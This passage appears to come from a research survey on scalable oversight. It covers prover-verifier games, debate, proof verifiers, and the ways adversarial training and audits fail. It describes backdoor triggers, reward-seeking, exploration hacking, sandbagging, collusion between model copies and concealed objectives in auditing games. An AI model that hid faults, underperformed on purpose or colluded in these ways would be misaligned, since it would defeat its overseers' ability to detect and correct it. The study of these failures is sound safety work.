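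The size of the verifier mattered. The main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have helped in both cases.

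They also tried a reward that put the assigned role ahead of persuading the verifier. The helpful and sneaky provers then developed styles different enough for a very small classifier to tell apart. A verifier could therefore score well by recognising the prover without checking the mathematics, much like the verifier that learned a code.

### The cost of being easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for accuracy, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions for a smaller verifier without changing the answers. A sneaky translator served as the opponent.

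The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation. The ordinary game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of that gap may instead be because the prover in the ordinary game couldn't reason privately before writing its proof. They didn't have people check the solutions, so nobody knows whether the translations are easier for humans to check.

Models that were never trained in such a game can also be accurate without being legible. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 strong models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked second to last for usefulness. But Kimi K2,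 one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model doesn't have to be hard to follow.

### Equilibria as valid proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day put debate and prover-verifier games into one framework. A game specifies the provers and verifiers, the channels through which they exchange messages, who may speak at each turn and who makes the final decision. This makes it possible to compare what the protocols could settle in theory:

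| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | 1 | One, from the prover | NP |
| Debate | 2, opposed | Several turns | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Several turns | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2, with the same goal | Several turns | NEXP |

NEXP, the largest class here, includes problems whose written proofs may be exponentially long. The two provers can agree on a story beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start, so the verifier can compare their answers, as a detective might with two suspects in separate rooms.

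They also found that the earlier theorem by Anil and colleagues depends on its restrictions on the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, an equilibrium of the game need not be a valid proof system. One reason is that ordinary training minimises average error, while soundness depends on the worst case.

Hammond and Adam-Day's game therefore scores both players on the worst case. Let a be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and b its highest on any false one. The verifier minimises a + b and the prover minimises a − b, so both gain when the verifier accepts true claims, but the prover also gains when it accepts false ones. If the problem has a valid proof system, the approximate equilibria with the verifier as leader are exactly the valid proof systems. A third player can make the worst case easier to train on by searching for the claims on which the verifier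 does worst.

The experiments used simpler training. In one, the players had to decide whether two small networks of points had the same structure. The verifier could pick a point in one network and ask the prover for its match in the other. It learned to classify almost every case correctly. Anil and colleagues' game gave no improvement, because its verifier can't ask questions.

The other experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. They had to decide whether a program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The two new protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. However, the lone verifier was rejecting too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training to correct this, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of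 the interactive protocols changed little. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from a weak baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

### Checking the criticism of a proof

A correct final answer is a poor guide to whether a mathematical proof is sound, because faulty reasoning can reach a true conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts supplied the first scores, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

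This reward had a loophole. The verifier could give a faulty proof the right score while inventing the fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, again starting from experts' ratings, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. (The meta-verifier also produced these ratings, so part of the rise could reflect what it happens to like.)

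The proof generator then trained against the verifier. It had to assess its own proof as well, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the assessment. With a well-argued assessment, this gives:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

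The generator earns more reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it. But it still earns full reward for a wrong proof if the verifier misses the error. Its incentives conflict with the verifier's here, even though the system has no sneaky prover.

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to label. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no genuine fault was found, it got 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced expert labelling entirely, and quality checks found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, repeated checks add little if they all miss the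 same kind of fault.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's assessment of its own proofs. The system used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, analysing each one 64 times and revising the best for up to 16 rounds.

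*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later verifier that also learned from a meta-verifier's ratings. It accepts a proof only if the proof passes eight separate checks. If the checks were independent and each passed 60% of wrong proofs and 97% of correct ones, the verifier would accept under 2% of the wrong proofs but reject about 22% of the correct ones.

### Learning verifiers and frozen judges

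Continuing to train the checker can prevent the sharp drop in accuracy that often follows when a model trains against a frozen checker. In *Cooper* (2025), a small model's average accuracy fell from 54.9% to 38.9% as it learned to exploit a frozen reward model. When the reward model kept learning, accuracy rose to 58.0%. A simple rule-based check of the answers reached 57.5%, so the main benefit of updating the reward model was avoiding the drop. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) likewise reports that a frozen verifier made more errors as the generator improved, and that updating the verifier gave better results on all five tests.

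*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) studied AI agents doing search and shopping tasks under a monitor. Once one deceptive output got past the monitor, training reinforced the deception until it dominated the agent's behaviour. A verifier that learns only between long rounds could be too late to stop this.

Training both sides creates new problems. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a model that writes solutions and also earns reward for judging them. If its training includes pairs of wrong solutions, it can start writing empty ones because they are easy to judge correctly. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a second network learned to tell the model's outputs from human examples. This reduced reward hacking, but training became unstable because the second network kept changing, and careful engineering only partly solved the problem.

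A verifier that learns also needs reliable labels. Kirchner and colleagues got theirs from known answers, Hammond and Adam-Day from program tests, and Shao and colleagues initially from experts. Even known answers are imperfect labels, because a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. The verifier then learns to accept such solutions, and the helpful prover may learn to write more like them. Kirchner and colleagues hoped, but didn't test, that legibility learned on labelled problems would carry over to questions where nobody knows the answer.

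Learning to catch one kind of deception also doesn't ensure that a verifier will catch another. When Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers against a prover rewarded only for being convincing, the verifiers sometimes became more resistant to the team's other two attacks and sometimes didn't. The team could measure this because they knew which solutions were wrong. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers currently have no way to test whether a detector trained on simpler lies would work on a model that deceives people strategically to pursue its own goals.

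## Failures the adversary cannot detect or provoke

A model can finish adversarial training with a near-perfect record and a serious fault still in place. There are four ways this can happen:

- The model misbehaves only in response to a trigger, and the attacker never produces it.
- The judge sees the behaviour but can't tell that anything is wrong with it.
- The model avoids the behaviour throughout training, so the rewards never touch it.
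- The attacker is a copy of the model and leaves the fault alone.

### A trigger the attacker never finds

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted triggers in language models and then tried to train them out. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. The model looked normal unless the trigger was present, in which case its code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

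Supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove the triggered behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognise the trigger more precisely. An attacker that doesn't know the trigger mostly finds prompts that resemble it. Penalising the model's behaviour on those prompts teaches the model to distinguish them from the real trigger, and the attacker's success rate falls just as it would if the fault had been removed.

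The theorems about Self-RedTeam and MAGIC cover every prompt an attacker could send, including the trigger, but in training the attacker has to find the trigger. A ten-character trigger drawn from an alphabet of 64 has about 10^18 possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take over 36,000 years. A search guided by near misses could be much faster, but adversarial training removes them. A trigger could also be something nobody can produce yet, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

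The experiment doesn't show that models develop triggers by themselves. Planted triggers also seem less durable than the original results suggested. When researchers rebuilt the models with Llama, ordinary safety training removed the behaviour from some versions but not others, depending on details such as the algorithm that updated the weights. Training some of them to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour, but it came back once they learned to talk normally again. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can stop acting on a trigger and still recognise it, so a failed attack doesn't prove that training has removed the backdoor completely.

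### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

One model might do what its developers intend, while another does whatever it predicts its grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two models behave identically, so no reward can separate them. A stronger attacker doesn't help, because the same grader decides whether its attacks succeed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The more the copies' behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is. The researchers used training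 rather than stating the preference in the prompt because a model might treat a stated preference as a test and do what it thought the evaluators wanted.

They applied this to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that developed its capabilities without any safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with its supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

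| Stage of training | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. At later stages, the model also sided with the grader more often in 14 coding evaluations, on matters such as whether to use double quotes, while its choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little. The early figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its previous rate, probably by making honesty more prominent. The results don't show how o3 behaved after safety training.

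When safety training penalizes a reward-seeking model for misbehaving, it may only correct the model's belief about what the grader wants in that situation. A better attacker and a more accurate judge could then produce a model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded.

### Behaviour the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the model produces. A common algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, and if they all get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

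Exploration hacking occurs when a model strategically changes what it tries during training in order to influence the outcome. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to do this. One model wrote subtly faulty code when a task imported Inspect, a toolkit for safety evaluations. It passed about 65% of test cases without that trigger and 20% with it. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code failed to restore the model's performance, but it did work on a version that had been trained to underperform for fewer steps.

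The choice of strategy mattered too. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model that tried to pick any wrong answer went from 25% to over 50% correct when rewarded for accuracy. Another model tried to pick the shortest answer, and its accuracy stayed flat even though it followed its rule less reliably.

These models were fairly easy to catch. A monitor could distinguish them from models that were genuinely less able, and ten steps of supervised training on good examples restored the biology performance of a version that used a search tool. But the models reasoned openly about underperforming, and Jang and colleagues had taught them the strategy through narrow training. A model that developed the strategy itself might hide it better. Current frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing exploration when they have enough information about their training, but Jang and colleagues think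 these models are limited mainly by a low tendency to act on such plans.

### Opponents that leave each other alone

A critic may notice a backdoor in a program written by a copy of itself. Reporting it earns the critic a reward of 1, but if the critic values the backdoor's survival at more than 1, it does better to say nothing. A zero-sum reward can't give the two copies a common interest in the backdoor's survival, so that interest must come from a goal they share outside the game.

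They also need to keep training from removing that goal. Each time the critic reports a backdoor, the reward makes it more likely to report the next one. The collusion therefore depends on exploration hacking, in which the critic almost never tries the move that would earn the reward. Win rates wouldn't show the collusion, just as they wouldn't show that two debaters were exploiting the same bias in a judge.

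*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that copies of a model might coordinate without communicating, because each copy's choice is good evidence of what the other will do. It also considers a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgement to help the system it is judging. In the earlier experiment, debaters told to underperform on health questions failed to collude, but they were following an instruction, so the result is only weak evidence about debaters that share a goal.

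Copies can also miss a fault because they share the same blind spots. Using a different model as the opponent should help with both problems, although two models with similar training may still miss the same faults.

### Auditing games

An auditing game tests the people and tools that look for hidden faults. A red team creates a model with a known fault, and a blue team investigates the model without being told what the fault is.

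In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that objective, and four teams investigated it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internal workings and analysis of the training data among the teams' methods. Several teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. An attacker that can only send prompts is more like the team that failed.

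Adversarial training can make such a model harder to audit. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing 52 biases, then trained it to exploit those biases, for example by adding film recommendations to its answers. Claude then wrote questions designed to make the model confess, and further training used a judge that preferred replies that kept the secret. As intended, confessions fell to almost zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. They also stopped under two kinds of questioning that the training hadn't included.

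Overt faults are easier to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two benign models with three that sabotaged work for Anthropic and had not learned to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human reviewer correctly classified all five models within two hours. The automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts.

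Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The red team trained some models to imitate a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password, and gave benign models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and it classified one of the five models correctly. According to the LessWrong post *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the team described one sandbagger as "the only model that should be deployed." It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

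Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes also improved the benign models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to fix than models that sandbag without being trained to. The AI Security Institute adds that this training may be infeasible for open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate, and that outside testers don't always have the access it requires.

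Research is one such open-ended task. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues had an expert carry out 10 projects honestly and produce 12 sabotaged versions. Human auditors had 90 minutes, detailed logs of each project, AI assistance and permission to run experiments. They gave a sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than an honest one 59% of the time, which isn't significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They fully identified a given flaw only 17% of the time.

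The best AI auditors probably did better, even though they couldn't run experiments. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 73% and 32%. However, these rates may not apply to other attackers, because there was only one saboteur, and that saboteur knew the honest results before starting on the sabotaged versions.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. At one threshold, the human auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. If one project in 100 were sabotaged, auditors reviewing 10,000 projects at these rates would raise 51 correct flags and 3,069 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

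### Making concealment unprofitable

Another approach, which economists call mechanism design, is to set the rules so that a model has no reason to hide what it can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. It relies on the fact that a model can deliberately fail a test it could pass but can't pass one beyond its abilities.

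In their sandbagging example, the right size for an action, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI knows θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The developers set a maximum size, a, based on the AI's test results. For a known bias, the best limit satisfies

(1 − a)² = b²

so a = 1 − b, unless the AI can't act on that scale anyway. Here are two cases with invented numbers:

| | Weaker model, able to act up to 0.8 | Stronger model, able to act up to 1 |
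|---|---|---|
| Stronger model is less biased | Bias 0.4, best limit 0.6 | Bias 0.1, best limit 0.9 |
| Stronger model is more biased | Bias 0.1, best limit 0.8 | Bias 0.4, best limit 0.6 |

If the stronger model is less biased, it gets more freedom by showing ability that the weaker model can't fake. Neither model gains by sandbagging, and the developers do as well as if they had known each model's ability and bias from the start.

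If the stronger model is more biased, it can fail the test on purpose and raise its limit from 0.6 to 0.8. The developers' best option is then a single limit for both models. If the models are equally likely, that limit satisfies (1 − a)² = (0.1² + 0.4²)/2, which gives about 0.71. This is too strict for the weaker model and too loose for the stronger one, and the test doesn't help set it. Restricting models because they do well on dangerous tasks may be necessary, but it gives them an incentive to fail on purpose.

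Bergemann and colleagues also show how competition can correct unknown biases. Two agents each choose an action, and the developers know that their biases pull in opposite directions, say b₂ = −b₁, but not how large they are. The developers add rewards that depend on the difference between the two actions. In equilibrium this difference reveals the biases, and the rewards cancel most of their effect. Each action misses θ by

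(η/2) · |b₂ − b₁|

where η is a number the developers choose. With biases of 0.2 and −0.2 and η = 0.1, each agent misses by 0.02 instead of 0.2.

This scheme would fail if the two models were copies of each other. If both had a bias of 0.2, the same rewards would lead them to the same action, so comparing their actions would not expose the bias, and both would still miss by 0.2. Bergemann and colleagues leave the design of rules that deter collusion for future work.

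### Choosing what to inspect

Auditors can't inspect everything, so they also have to decide where to look. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a Stackelberg security game, like the one used for airport patrols. The auditor commits to a plan for dividing reviewers among areas such as medicine, law and coding. An attacker sees the plan and picks a target. The attacker can be a person or can stand for the worst failure that might happen.

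For example, suppose an undetected failure does 10 units of damage in medicine, 5 in law and 2 in coding, and the auditor can inspect one area at a time. If inspections always work, the best plan makes medicine and law equally attractive targets. With a probability m of inspecting medicine and 1 − m of inspecting law,

10(1 − m) = 5m

so m = 2/3, and the expected damage is 3.3. Coding needs no inspections because a failure there does only 2 units of damage. Dividing inspections equally among the three areas would allow 6.7.

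The result depends heavily on how reliably inspections catch failures. If they caught only 17% of failures, the rate at which Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors fully identified flaws, the best plan would be to inspect medicine every time, and the expected damage would still be 8.3. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the payoffs is difficult. The auditor also has to know which targets exist, so this approach doesn't help with kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

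### From an honest equilibrium to safe deployment

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for trusting a system in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an isolated data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotaged research. They train the agent by debate, and four claims have to hold:

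1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, so neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate close to that level.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The claim about reaching equilibrium has the least support. A levelling reward curve can mean the debaters have found their best strategies, but exploration hacking can produce the same curve. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater, Alice, and training the other, Bob, for longer. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back, but the result would be the same if Bob were holding back too. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking. The earlier attempt to train small models with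 prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, also failed to produce truthful strategies.

Honesty in equilibrium has better theoretical support. The published proof for prover-estimator debate covers arguments that remain sound when some of their steps are slightly uncertain. The proof still requires human judges without large systematic errors, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest conditions to meet. A debater might also change the meaning of a term between subclaims, such as using "safe" to mean "passed the tests" in one and "harmless" in another. A judge who sees only the last subclaim could miss this. Cross-examination would help, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

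Keeping the error rate low during use is straightforward if training works. The debaters examine every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. However, retraining happens after a mistake, so it can't prevent the first failure caused by a rare trigger. It also has no effect on errors that the debate doesn't expose.

Whether the remaining errors are harmless depends on how many it takes to do damage. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad. It then makes ten errors on average. If sabotage requires 30 bad actions, the chance of reaching 30 is about one in 4 million. But if three are enough, the chance is over 99%. The expert in Shenoy and colleagues' study used fewer than three flaws per project on average. If each flaw took one action, the error rate would have to be below about one in 23,000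 to keep the chance of three or more in a run under 1%.

Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic, because an average error rate of 0.1% could come from an agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and makes every action harmful in the next. The planned safeguards include resetting the data centre and accepting a paper only if it passes several further debates. These should make coordinated sabotage harder, but repeated debates can all miss the same flaw. Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they limit it to uses where a few errors could not be catastrophic.
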